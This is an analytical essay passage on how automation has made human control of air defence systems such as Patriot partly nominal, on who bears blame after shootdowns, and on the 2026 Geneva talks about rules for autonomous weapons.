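International relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that automation had already made human control of air defence largely nominal. Over several decades, militaries automated tracking, then identification and ranking, and in some modes firing. Operators had less and less to do but still had to catch the computer's mistakes, often within seconds and with little information of their own.

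Bode and Watts argue more broadly that because states treated air defence systems as normal and acceptable, everyday practice established how much human control was enough, without any public decision. Diplomats who later debated autonomous weapons often set existing air defence systems aside as uncontroversial, although these were the best evidence they had about supervising automated weapons.

In their view, control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and have the time and ability to question what the system proposes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, but little of the understanding or ability to question that control requires. The officer with 46 seconds might meet all three conditions if well trained and well informed, but the officer with 2 seconds cannot meet the third,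 whatever the training.

The evidence that an operator's control can become nominal comes largely from the design of the systems and from accidents. Accidents exaggerate how often supervision fails, because there is usually no inquiry when an operator correctly refuses to fire at an airliner. In 1988 the captain of USS Sides judged Iran Air 655 harmless, and the public knows this only because another ship shot the aircraft down. The cases therefore support the claim but cannot show how often control becomes nominal.

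Defenders of current practice reply that people also exercise control before the last few seconds, when they design and test the system, train on it, write the rules of engagement and choose the mode. This is close to the official American view, since the Congressional Research Service describes human judgement as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. CNAS notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

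This reply is right that most of the control lies in the earlier stages, but someone can check whether that control worked. Before the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot's software, IFF codes and crew training all had faults. A military that relies on earlier control has to show that it worked, and can't do so by pointing to the soldier who approved the launch.

Another reply is that refusing automation would leave crews undefended. If a missile allows only 2 seconds to respond, requiring careful approval means accepting the hit. Automatic mode also worked well for Patriot crews against ballistic missiles in 2003. The argument is very hard to dispute for fast missiles and large salvos, but Bode and Watts could accept it and still object to calling the result meaningful control.

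The reply is much weaker when a crew has time to check a track, as the crew of Vincennes did. A navy can use veto mode against missiles that leave no alternative, and require approval with an outside check for slower tracks. This arrangement fails if the computer misclassifies the track, as Patriot did with the F/A-18.

### Who takes the blame

If human control is partly nominal, the officer who approves an engagement may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her comparison the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it.

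Records of an engagement make this more likely. They may show who pressed the button and at what second, while a committee may have decided years earlier to define a missile broadly. The officer was also the last person who could have stopped the launch, so it is easy to assume afterwards that the officer had a fair chance to do so.

The air defence cases only partly fit this worry. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over Vincennes, and US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown. After Gettysburg, investigators strongly criticised Captain Hodges, but the Navy also accepted part of the responsibility. The opposite problem, in which so many people share responsibility that nobody answers for the deaths, looks at least as serious.

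The US directive provides a basis for dividing responsibility more fairly, because it assigns duties to the officials who oversee testing, the services that train crews and the commanders who use the weapons, as well as to operators. It also requires that the relevant personnel can audit the technology and data sources. An inquiry could therefore ask what each person knew and could have changed at the time. The officer who had 2 seconds to act should answer for ignoring a clear order to hold fire, but the captain should answer for choosing automatic mode near an airway, and the service for a fault it knew about but did not disclose to the crew.

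Fear of blame can also distort the decision. An officer who expects punishment for a friendly-fire death but sympathy if a missile gets through may refuse sound plans. If the officer expects the reverse, approving every plan is safer for the officer. Clearly recording who chose the mode and settings before an attack begins would reduce both pressures.

### The decision in Geneva

International rules could eventually set a firmer standard. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)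 urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to their opposition.

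The experts must also decide what the rules will cover. If they exempt the defence of crewed ships, as the US directive partly does, the agreement may change little in an operations room. If they include it, they will need a standard that a crew under missile attack can meet. The Red Cross proposed in 2021 that autonomous weapons should allow effective supervision and timely intervention. An officer with 46 seconds and good information could plausibly meet that standard, but whether an officer with 2 seconds could meet it would depend on how the experts define "timely".
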